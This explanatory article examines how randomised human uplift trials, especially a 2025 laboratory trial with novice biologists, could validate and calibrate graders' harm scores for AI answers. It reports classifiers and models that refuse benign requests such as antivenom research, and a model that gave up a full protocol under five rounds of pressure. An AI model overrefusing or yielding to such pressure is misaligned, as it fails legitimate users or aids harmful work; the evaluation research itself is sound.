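# Using human uplift trials to check and calibrate judgments of how harmful AI outputs are

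## What the trials measure and what the cheaper judgments do

A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI model and compares how well they do a task. Researchers use these trials mainly to learn whether a chatbot helps untrained people with dangerous work, such as the laboratory steps for making a virus. A trial can take months to plan and run, so AI companies cannot run one for every decision about whether an answer is safe to give. They rely instead on harm judgments, which are scores or labels for how harmful a model's answer is. A grader makes these judgments by reading the answer, which is quick and cheap. A trial measures what people manage to do with a model's answers, which is closer to the harm that developers want to prevent. Trials could therefore be used to check the judgments, though they are expensive.

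### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of writing. This stage does little to teach it to refuse requests, so developers add refusal afterwards. The model answers many requests, a grader scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. A score used this way is a training signal.

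The grader can be a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and test the models adversarially. People are too slow to score everything that training produces, so model judges do much of the scoring. These are language models that developers prompt to score another model's answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used automated scoring in GPT-5's safety training. A model judge with access to the written safety policy removed unsafe examples. Later in training, each answer's reward was the product of two scores, one for how well it followed the policy and one for how helpful it was, so an answer that plainly broke the policy earned no reward, however helpful it was.

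A classifier is a model that developers train on labelled examples for a narrower task, flagging harmful requests or answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one for chemical weapons. Its artificial training examples were generated from a written list of harmful topics, from acquiring ingredients to delivering the finished agent. Adding a second list, of harmless topics, improved the classifier significantly. Developers can run a classifier while people are using a model and block what it flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such classifiers as a further layer of protection around a model already trained to refuse.

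The intended meaning of a high harm score has changed over time. OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for it. According to Yuan and colleagues, the newer policy depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". In its tests of attempts to trick the model, OpenAI likewise scores answers on whether they could meaningfully facilitate a harmful request. The last two criteria require a grader to predict how an answer would affect what people can do. To predict this correctly, the grader would have to know what someone could do before and after reading the answer, but the grader has only the text.

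### How a grader misses harm, and how a grader sees harm that is not there

Suppose someone asks why the cells in a flask keep dying, and the model names the right cause. To a rater who doesn't know biology, this looks like help with homework. The rater can't assess the technical details that determine whether the answer saves the person a month of failed attempts on the way to making something dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, list limited knowledge of the field among the weaknesses of human raters, and add that even biosecurity specialists disagree considerably about how much risk AI adds. To check their automated graders, Yuan and colleagues recruited reviewers with a good record on office-type knowledge work to rate answers about illicit behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). These reviewers can probably judge advice about stealing cars,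 but they seem less likely to be able to tell a working virology protocol from a broken one.

Wording can mislead a grader too. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of the same question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the version phrased as an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. They attribute this to training that focused on the intent implied in the request. The problem is worse in biology because, by their account, most high-risk questions could just as well come from a legitimate researcher, and a question that looks like general science can lead to highly dangerous content.

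Harm can also build up over many answers, none of which looks bad by itself. In the conversations about self-harm and violence that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, typically no single message revealed harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole could. Technical help can build up in the same way. A novice who works on a project for weeks will ask what to order, how long to wait, what a cloudy flask means and why yesterday's attempt failed. A judge that scores these answers one at a time may pass every one of them and miss how much they help the novice when combined.

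The opposite error is to rate text as dangerous when it helps nobody, which can happen because the text is wrong. Joe Torres, who worked on a laboratory trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined participants' conversations from the same trial and found models recommending the wrong pieces of DNA for an assembly step. A rater could reasonably score a confident, detailed protocol for work with a virus as dangerous, even though a novice who followed it might fail. This should give a developer little reassurance, because a later model may give the correct version in much the same tone and at the same length, and a grader who could not spot the error would not notice the correction either.

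Accurate text may also add nothing, because a person could have found it with a search engine in a minute. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, and the exercise ends once the model produces it. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that reports of red-teaming rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

Another error is to treat a topic as a harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available classifier, points out that categories such as cyber abuse and self-harm include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, among them defensive analysis, journalism and support for victims. A classifier that has learned to recognise only the topic will block them all. Some blocking of legitimate requests is deliberate. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and accepts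 that they will stop some benign uses. This hurts people whose harmless requests are refused, and without a measure of harm outside the classifier, it is hard to know how wide a margin is justified.

Comparing graders with one another does not expose these errors. Yuan and colleagues found that their human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated graders about which models were safer. This supports using automated graders in place of people, but the two would also agree if both mistook a broken protocol for a working one. Catching a shared mistake requires a reference measure, a more trusted measurement used to check a cheaper one. Researchers often call the reference measure ground truth, but here it is a trial, which has errors of its own.

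### Uplift, and how a trial measures it

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than a similar person can do with only other available resources. A chatbot that explains a procedure perfectly therefore provides no uplift to someone who would have managed just as well with videos and textbooks.

Others use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, that Britain's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and that OpenAI has at times used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another. The last meaning involves no people, so readers should check which meaning applies when a company document makes a claim about "uplift".

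Researchers usually assign participants at random to one of two groups, called arms. They let the control arm use the internet and whatever other resources they allow, and they give the other arm all of that plus the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this design with novices, people with little or no training in the field of the task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more skilled than those who do not, and in a simple comparison of users with non-users, that difference would look like an effect of the model. Participants work on a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one.

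Uplift trials can be run outside a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on questions and programming tasks done at a computer. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third arm in which the model does the task alone, because two arms cannot show whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's output.

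Developers routinely test what a model knows by giving it an exam, which requires no human participants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. A novice has to think of the right questions, recognise bad answers and carry out the good ones by hand.

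Trials commonly report their result as a risk ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. (The name comes from medicine, where the event that researchers count is often an illness.) Take an invented trial with 100 novices in each arm. Twenty succeed with the internet alone and 30 succeed with the model as well. The success rates are 20% and 30%, and the risk ratio is

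$$\frac{30/100}{20/100} = 1.5.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no measured uplift, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the group with the model did worse. The ratio doesn't show how large the two rates are. Three successes with the model against two without it also gives 1.5, but the difference is one person, who may have been lucky. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that case as a warning flag, because the model may have made possible something that was impossible before.

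Most of the evidence comes from biology because a chatbot might supply the skill that laboratory work requires. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that skill is one of the main barriers, since people with modest means can obtain the equipment and materials. Developers also had reason to want this evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because, Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Published laboratory trials have had between about ten and about 150 participants.

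### Validating, calibrating and training are different uses of a trial

A proposal to "ground" harm judgments in uplift trials can mean any of three things, and they ask very different amounts of the evidence.

Validation is testing whether a cheap measure tracks the reference measure at all. Imagine a developer with four models and a trial for each. A model judge has scored the answers of each model from 0 to 10 for harm. The judge scores single answers and a trial yields one result for a whole model, so the developer first averages the scores. Suppose the averages are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the trials gave risk ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The judge has passed, since higher scores go with more uplift. Had the same trials come out at 1.3, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.1, the scores would have told the developer next to nothing about uplift, however sensible each one looked on the page. (Real results come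 with wide margins of error and will never line up so neatly.)

Calibration is fitting the rule that converts a cheap score into the value of the reference measure it predicts. In the tidy version of the example the rule is

$$\text{risk ratio} = 0.8 + 0.1 \times \text{score},$$

and a fifth model with an average score of 7 would get a predicted risk ratio of 1.5 without a trial of its own. A judge can pass validation and still need this step. Suppose that a second judge gives the four models 1, 2, 3 and 4. It ranks them just as well as the first judge did, but a developer who kept the old alarm level of 7 would never hear the alarm. For the second judge a risk ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a score of 3.5.

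The closest published proposal is from Vaccaro and colleagues. They suggest using a regression (a fitted equation) to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on several public benchmarks. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set threshold. The benchmarks test capability, whereas the developer in the example used harm judgments, but the logic is the same. They offer the proposal as an initial step.

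Training on the trial's result would mean rewarding a model for how little its users achieved on the dangerous task. But training needs a score for each of a great many answers, and a trial takes weeks of work to produce one comparison between two groups of people. In practice, a trial can therefore influence what a model learns only through the judgments of harmfulness that it has helped to correct.

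## Stating what a harm judgment should predict

Suppose a model judge scores an answer 7 out of 10 for harm. To check that score against a trial, evaluators must first write down what it should predict. The 7 might stand for how alarming the subject is, how plainly the answer breaks a written policy, or how much further a beginner would get by following it. Only the last resembles what a trial measures. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology, reports expected harm in a stated unit, "rubric points per query", and warns that these points are not a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

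### What graders are asked

Human raters usually get a short scale and a list of things to look for. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of university students compared the answers of three small models, giving 0 to a harmless answer and up to 3 to the most harmful. The criteria covered discrimination, offensive content, encouragement of violence or crime, leaked personal information and bullying. The researchers left out factual errors because spotting them takes outside knowledge. A rater who followed these instructions would have no reason to score a dangerous recipe that works above one that doesn't.

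Experts tend to work from a rubric that splits the judgment into parts. Jin and colleagues' rubric gives up to 25 points each for how complete an answer is, how easily someone could carry it out, how easily they could get what it calls for, and how far it goes beyond public sources. Experts can also label requests instead of answers. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 biology questions in three sets, which cover a narrow group of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, research with both good and bad uses, and biology that a model should always explain. A question entered the collection only after three rounds of review and a consensus, which makes the labels clean but doesn't show how far the reviewers differed at the start.

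The prompt, the written instructions that a model receives, sets the question a model judge answers, and its wording varies a good deal. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several widely used prompts. With one, the judge decides whether the answer gives specific details that address the harmful request. With another, it scores the answer from 1 to 10 for clarity, detail and accuracy. With a third, called StrongReject, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, although a convincing answer can be wrong. Under this prompt, a judge that is unsure chooses the higher score.

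A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, so it predicts whatever those labels stood for. Yang and colleagues trained one on 300 examples. The labels for 200 of them came from counting the words an answer shared with a known harmful answer, and the other 100 came from human annotations of harm. None of the labels recorded whether anyone had managed to use the text.

### How researchers check a grader

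The normal check is to have other graders score the same answers and see how often they agree. The simplest figure is the percentage of matching labels, which misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that two graders read 100 answers and each flags ten as harmful, but only two answers are on both lists. They agree on 84 of the 100, counting the 82 that both let pass. Two graders who each flagged ten answers at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

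$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, a model judge matched two experts on 78% to 87% of 100 dialogues, yet kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They gave a judge the same answers to questions about regulated advice, such as financial advice, in six languages. Its safety verdicts matched almost 99% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two sets of labels, was 0.09. The judge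 called nearly everything safe, and the few answers it called unsafe differed between languages.

Developers and researchers often treat a good kappa as enough. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 to 0.74 between model judges and human annotators on 80 examples, and on that basis accepts the judges as a "reliable proxy for human safety judgments". That claim is reasonable as worded, but the check only covers how well the judges predict what people would say about a text, not what people could do with it.

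*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is an early example from biology. It used RAND's automated grader to score instructions that 11 models wrote for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both since replaced, scored highest. In preliminary tests the grader did as well as human experts who used the same rubrics. The researchers suggested that automated grading might reduce the need for expensive studies with human participants, though they wanted a more rigorous test of its accuracy first. Their result supports using the grader in place of an expert with a rubric, but it does not show whether a person in a lab would get further with a higher-scoring protocol. The researchers list the order of steps among the unsolved problems in rubric design, and a beginner who does the right steps in the wrong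 order will often fail.

Atil and colleagues show how agreement among models can mislead. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B rank the same answers as the students did for 984 prompts, and measured the overlap between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The three models scored 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then rated the answers to 85 of the prompts. Their overlap was 0.66 with the students and 0.44 to 0.57 with the models. The sample is small, the experts were not independent of the study, and better models exist now. Still, a developer who had compared GPT-4o only with Sonnet would have seen an overlap of 0.79 and not known that both models agreed much less with the students.

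The most useful recent figures for dangerous chemistry and biology come from Jin and colleagues. Three specialists scored 50 answers for harm without knowing which model had written them or how the model judge, GPT-4o-mini, had scored them. The specialists' scores were close to one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical scores). The judge ranked the answers in a roughly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.63 against the specialists' average, but its scores were 18.4 points higher on a scale of 100. The judge's score was typically about 32 points above the specialists' for answers they considered safe, while the typical gap was about two points for answers they considered unsafe. A developer who used this judge to set a refusal threshold would therefore risk blocking many answers that specialists consider harmless.

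The specialists agreed least about how far an answer went beyond public sources. Two gave an average of just over 4 points out of 25, and the third gave almost 10. Alpha was 0.54 for this part of the rubric and at least 0.77 for the other three. This is a problem because uplift depends on what a model adds to the sources people already have, and expert scores are least dependable on that part of the rubric.

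### How graders can agree and still be wrong

For example, two graders might judge eight protocols, four long and four short, by the amount of detail, and both mark the four long ones as harmful. Two of the long protocols work, and so do two of the short ones. The graders agree perfectly with each other, which gives a kappa of 1. But their labels correctly identify whether a protocol works in only four of the eight cases, which gives a kappa of 0. Adding a third grader with the same habit would make the agreement look more solid without making the labels more accurate.

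Graders can pick up a shared habit from their instructions. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three of the paper's authors rated 150 answers to check a model judge, using the same definitions of harm that the judge had received. If those definitions left something out, neither the human ratings nor the judge's would account for it. Models may also learn the same habits from similar training text, which is one possible reason why Atil and colleagues' models resembled one another so closely.

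HarmMetric Eval avoids some of this by using answers whose category is known in advance. For each harmful request, Yang and colleagues assembled four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless ones included refusals, answers to a different request, repetitions of the question, and promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after them. A grader earned half the credit for a request if it scored all four harmful answers above all the safe replies, such as refusals. It earned the other half if it also scored them above the irrelevant and useless answers. The dataset has more than 3,500 pairs of requests and answers.

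The best existing method was a crude one, a version of ROUGE that measures only how many of the words in a reference answer appear in the answer being scored. It got 0.823 out of 1, compared with 0.750 for the best prompted judge, which used GPT-4o, and 0.613 for the best existing classifier. The empty promises caused much of the error. One judge gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1, despite an instruction in its prompt to count them as safe. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it rated a bare promise of a guide as more harmful than an answer that described actual methods.

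ROUGE did well here because an empty promise shares few words with a real answer. Developers should not rely on word overlap, though, because a protocol with one wrong temperature shares nearly all of its words with the correct version and would score almost the same. Yang and colleagues require a harmful answer to give "logically sound and effective assistance", but people checked this by reading, and the useless answers in the collection are obviously useless. The benchmark can show that a judge mistakes a promise for help, but it has no category for a long, plausible protocol with a fault that would waste a month of a novice's time.

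Disagreement also needs interpreting, because it can mean that graders are answering different questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three expert raters of mental health chatbots. In 163 of the 170 cases where one of them gave an answer 4 out of 5 for its handling of boundaries, another gave it 2. That pattern is too regular to be carelessness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw something similar with the regulated-advice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers as unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other five judges mostly judged the advice itself. Averaging scores like these produces a number that doesn't measure what either set of graders was judging.

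To find out whether graders are right, researchers need to compare their scores with something other than another grader's scores. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in AI applications with a ranking drawn from recorded incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance alone. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because the comparison covered only 17 risks and incident records have gaps. Still, it is the right kind of test, and uplift trials could provide one for biology if the score and the trial are about the same thing.

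### Where a harm score and a trial part ways

Harm judgments and trial results usually describe different things, and a harmless task makes the differences easier to see. In an invented trial, 200 beginners have eight weeks to grow oyster mushrooms at home, and anyone who harvests half a kilogram succeeds. All of them can search the web, and a random half can also use a chatbot. In the web-only group, 40 out of 100 succeed, compared with 60 out of 100 in the chatbot group. A grader reads the chatbot's answers one at a time and rates each from 0 to 10 for how much it would help someone grow mushrooms. The grader rates helpfulness instead of harm, but everything else works as it would for a dangerous task.

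A grader scores single answers, but the trial measures the effect of weeks of access to the chatbot. For example, on the first day the chatbot writes a participant a long guide, which the grader scores 9. In the third week the participant mentions green patches in the bag, and the chatbot replies in one line that this is mould and the bag should go in the bin. The grader scores this reply 2, but it may save the harvest, because the participant still has five weeks to start again. The average of the two scores is 5.5, which has no obvious connection with the 20 extra harvests in the trial.

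The same holds for dangerous work. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that harmful uses are unlikely to result from a single prompt and would need many exchanges, alternating with laboratory results. Scoring whole conversations helps somewhat. Jin and colleagues did this in a separate test that put pressure on models over five rounds. One model refused the opening request in 20 characters but had supplied a complete operational protocol by the fifth round, which a grader of first replies would have missed. But their judge scored how well the model resisted the pressure. A trial's result also depends on what the person did between messages, which no transcript fully records.

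**Content versus content that a search engine would not have given.** The guide that scored 9 is excellent, but much the same guide is printed on the packet of mushroom spawn, which the grader never saw, and comes up in the first few search results. The people without the chatbot therefore have it too, so it may add almost nothing to the difference between the groups.

Uplift includes this comparison by definition, but harm rubrics handle it less well. On Jin and colleagues' scale, content at the level of common knowledge earns 15 points out of 25. An answer at that level on all four parts of the rubric would score 60 out of 100, even though a control group could quickly find all of it without the model. In their collection, Marshall and colleagues instead place questions about commonly known facts on risky subjects among those a model should always answer.

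A better instruction can close part of the gap. Yang and colleagues rewrote a judge's prompt so that an answer counted as useful only if it added something to what the request already contained. Together with clearer criteria, this raised the judge's overall score from 0.730 to 0.786. The request is a very low baseline, but the same instruction could compare the answer with what an hour of searching would find. The judge would then need the results of such a search, perhaps by running one.

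**Unspecified reader versus defined user.** Suppose the chatbot writes, "Pasteurise the straw, add spawn at five per cent and keep the humidity up until pins form." A hobbyist would find this clear but would probably have managed without it. A complete beginner may not know what a pin is or how hot the water should be. The sentence might be most useful to someone who has grown mushrooms once from a kit. A grader who is asked how helpful the sentence is, but not told to whom, will imagine a reader, and experts can easily imagine one like themselves who fills in the missing steps without noticing.

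A trial can't be vague in this way, because it recruits particular people. Some of the newer work on judgments now describes the user too. Marshall and colleagues label each question with the presumed skill of the person asking, as low, medium or high. Jin and colleagues assume an adversary with general scientific knowledge, no expertise in the field and no laboratory. These descriptions are useful, but they also limit which trials the judgments can be compared with. For example, a judgment that assumes the user has no laboratory is a poor match for a trial that provides one.

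A harm score should keep the severity of the topic separate from the change in success. In the mushroom example, the value of the crop stands in for severity. Truffles are worth far more than oyster mushrooms, so a grader impressed by the crop's value will score advice on truffles higher. But truffles take years to grow, so nobody in an eight-week trial harvests any, with or without the chatbot, and the measured uplift is zero. The oyster mushroom advice produced 20 extra harvests of a cheap crop. A score that combines severity with helpfulness can't be compared with a trial result, because nobody can tell which of the two affected the score.

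Wintermute and colleagues found filters that seem to react mainly to a request's subject. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on two sets of biology tasks. One set came from published research and was full of alarming words, such as a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which someone developing an antivenom might want. The other set hid the hazard in attached data, such as a bland request for help producing a protein that the attached file shows to be toxic. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the research tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and most combinations refused the research tasks at least as often. Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, and the researchers attribute this to the wording of the requests. They add that the research tasks are not perfectly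 safe and that refusing some of them can be a legitimate choice. But a filter that blocks the antivenom question and allows the request for the toxic protein is not responding to what either answer would enable.

### Writing the target down

Severity still has to come into the decision somewhere. A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe can matter more than a large increase in the chance of a nuisance. The two are easier to handle apart:

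$$\text{added harm} = n \times (p_1 - p_0) \times s.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who try, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are their success rates with and without the model, and $s$ is the harm that one success would do. If 100 people attempt a task with a severity of 1 and the model raises their success rate by 20 percentage points, the added harm is 20. If they attempt a task with a severity of 1,000 and the model raises their success rate by one point, the added harm is 1,000. The formula is a simplification, since it assumes all successes are equally bad and leaves out people who try only because the model exists. A trial can contribute estimates of $p_1$ and $p_0$ on a proxy task. A risk ratio isn't enough by itself as the target, because it doesn't show how large the two rates are.

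Companies' risk categories already include part of what a harm judgment should predict. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one category covers the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low and moderate skill, and another covers high-impact biological weapons and highly skilled people. Both include a type of user and a level of severity. To compare a judgment with a trial, a developer would also have to specify the task, how long people have access to the model, and what resources they have without it.

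Some harm judgments have no such target. A slur hurts the person who reads it, and nobody has to succeed at a task first, so an uplift trial is the wrong reference measure for that part of a rater's scale. Developers should take those criteria out of the score before comparing it with a trial. For judgments about dangerous help, the target could take this form:

> This score predicts that [length of access] to [model and its safeguards], on top of [other resources], will raise the success rate of [kind of user] attempting [task] from [rate without the model] to [rate with it]. [Who] rated the severity of success at the dangerous task that this one stands in for as [level], based on [grounds].

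For the mushroom example, the sentence would be: "This score predicts that, among beginners trying to harvest half a kilogram of oyster mushrooms, eight weeks of access to the chatbot as well as the web, rather than the web alone, raises the share who succeed from 40% to 60%." The severity would be zero. For a dangerous task, "succeed" needs an equally exact definition, such as a laboratory result or an expert's score for a written plan. A developer can then put the details of the completed sentence in the judge's prompt or ask the judge to forecast the two success rates directly, as experts have done for some trials.

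The trial can't measure severity, because success at a proxy task does no damage and the data look the same whether the dangerous version of the task would make one person ill or start an epidemic. Specialists in disease or weapons have to judge the severity level, and the trial provides no way to check their judgment.

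## Choosing between laboratory outcomes and graded plans

A trial can check a harm judgment only if its result does not rest on the same kind of judgment. Suppose a model judge reads a chatbot's answers about growing cells and scores them for harm. If the trial ends with a machine counting the living cells in a participant's flask, the count doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the chatbot's answers. But if an expert scores the participant's written plan instead, both scores come from a person or model reading text about biology. Most public trials end with a graded plan. Hong and colleagues note that hands-on trials are rare and that the earlier ones were small or short.

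### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial with a laboratory outcome, and Hong and colleagues report its results. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates and about half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

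The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post in them, and firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and could switch between them freely. Everyone had taken the same four-hour course in using such models before the assignment.

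The models ran without safety classifiers, so how much they helped novices may differ from how much the public versions would. A developer who wants to compare harm scores with this trial should score answers from the same models, also run without classifiers.

Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which models the essential steps in building a virus from its genetic code. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

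Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people assessing their work did not. Each participant handed in samples under a code. Two couriers, who had no part in assessing or analysing the results, collected these and shuffled the two groups' samples together before assessment. Instruments then did most of the measuring. For example, an automated counter recorded how many cells were alive, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. This left little room for an assessor's belief that chatbots are dangerous to affect the result. The researchers had also publicly registered their main outcome before the participants started.

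That main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to about 1.18. The trial gives no sign of a very large effect, but it doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

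The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (one-sided P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison excludes 25 people after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in ways other than access to models.

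After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some positive effect. For the core sequence, the model gave 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the raw count. The estimate rose because the model also uses the results from the other tasks, which are more numerous and mostly favour the AI group. Combining the tasks this way is reasonable if chatbots help about equally with all of them, but less convincing if they help people grow cells and mislead them about DNA. The participants' conversations suggest that the help did vary by task.

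Active Site's summary gives the likely range of uplift as 0.69 to 2.4. That range applies to the estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence, not to the 1.42.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, though Active Site says it is committed to repeating it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025 and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is a judgment based on the quality of the models' advice, and a new trial could check it.

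### Final success, milestones and steps

The trial produced several outcomes that could serve as the reference measure, and they don't all support the same conclusion. For each task, the researchers defined final success and a milestone that showed partial progress. In cell culture, for example, the milestone was one successful round of growing the cells, while final success required three in a row, with a stricter standard in the later rounds. The table shows the share of each group that reached each outcome.

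| Task | Final success, internet only | Final success, with models | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 65% | 75% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

Completing the whole sequence is the outcome closest to the harm that developers worry about, since someone who completes only two of the three core tasks has no virus. It is also the hardest outcome to fake or dispute. But nearly everyone fails, and with nine successes in total, chance can easily hide a real effect.

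The few who succeed may also be unusual. In the internet group, about 18% succeeded at cloning and about 12% at virus production. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% did, so the same capable people seem to have succeeded at several tasks. A comparison of full successes therefore depends heavily on a handful of able novices and is less informative about the typical novice.

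Milestones give more successes to compare, but they also count progress that may never lead to final success. In cloning, the internet group was slightly ahead on final success, while the group with models was ahead on the milestone. A developer who treats a milestone as a measure of harm has to assume that people who get further within eight weeks would be more likely to finish if they had longer. That is plausible, but the trial did not run long enough to test it.

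A milestone is also not always an easier step towards the final outcome. In virus production, ten people in each group reached the milestone, but 14 people with models and nine without met the standard for final success. The two outcomes used different measurements, and the researchers had lowered the final standard to a fifth of its original value because participants had received only small amounts of material. They matched the new standard to what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before they knew which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have picked a value to favour either group. Still, people have to decide what counts as success even when a machine takes the measurement.

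The most detailed outcome was a count of steps. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, asking for materials and asking for the right ones. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of cloning. This sounds far more impressive than four successes against five, but the steps are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. The same people appear in all of them, and a group in which more people start a task will usually be ahead at the next few steps as well. For four of the steps, the only evidence was participants' own report that they had started. (Active Site's summary says 16 of 17 steps and doesn't explain the different count.)

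The researchers made better use of the steps when they measured how far each person got. For each task, they estimated the probability that having a model helped people get further, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. But these estimates depend on which steps the researchers included. The 22 steps don't include the milestone for virus production, on which the groups tied, but they do include an easier version of the same measurement.

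A later recount shows how counting the people who complete a step can mislead. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having asked for the right materials for cloning. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most of the others had failed in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. Others had used an unsuitable method. Only 29 people had made a final attempt that could have worked.

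On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded, or 21%. On the new count, it was 12 of 29, or 41%. The original rate suggests that people failed mainly because they lacked hands-on skill. The new rate suggests that many more of the failures came from wrong choices, which better advice could have prevented. The number of successes stayed at 12 because success depended only on whether the DNA matched the target. The recount required people to read notebooks, but only to check which pieces each participant had used, not to judge how dangerous something was. These figures cover only the group with models, and the internet group would need the same recount before anyone could compare the two at this step.

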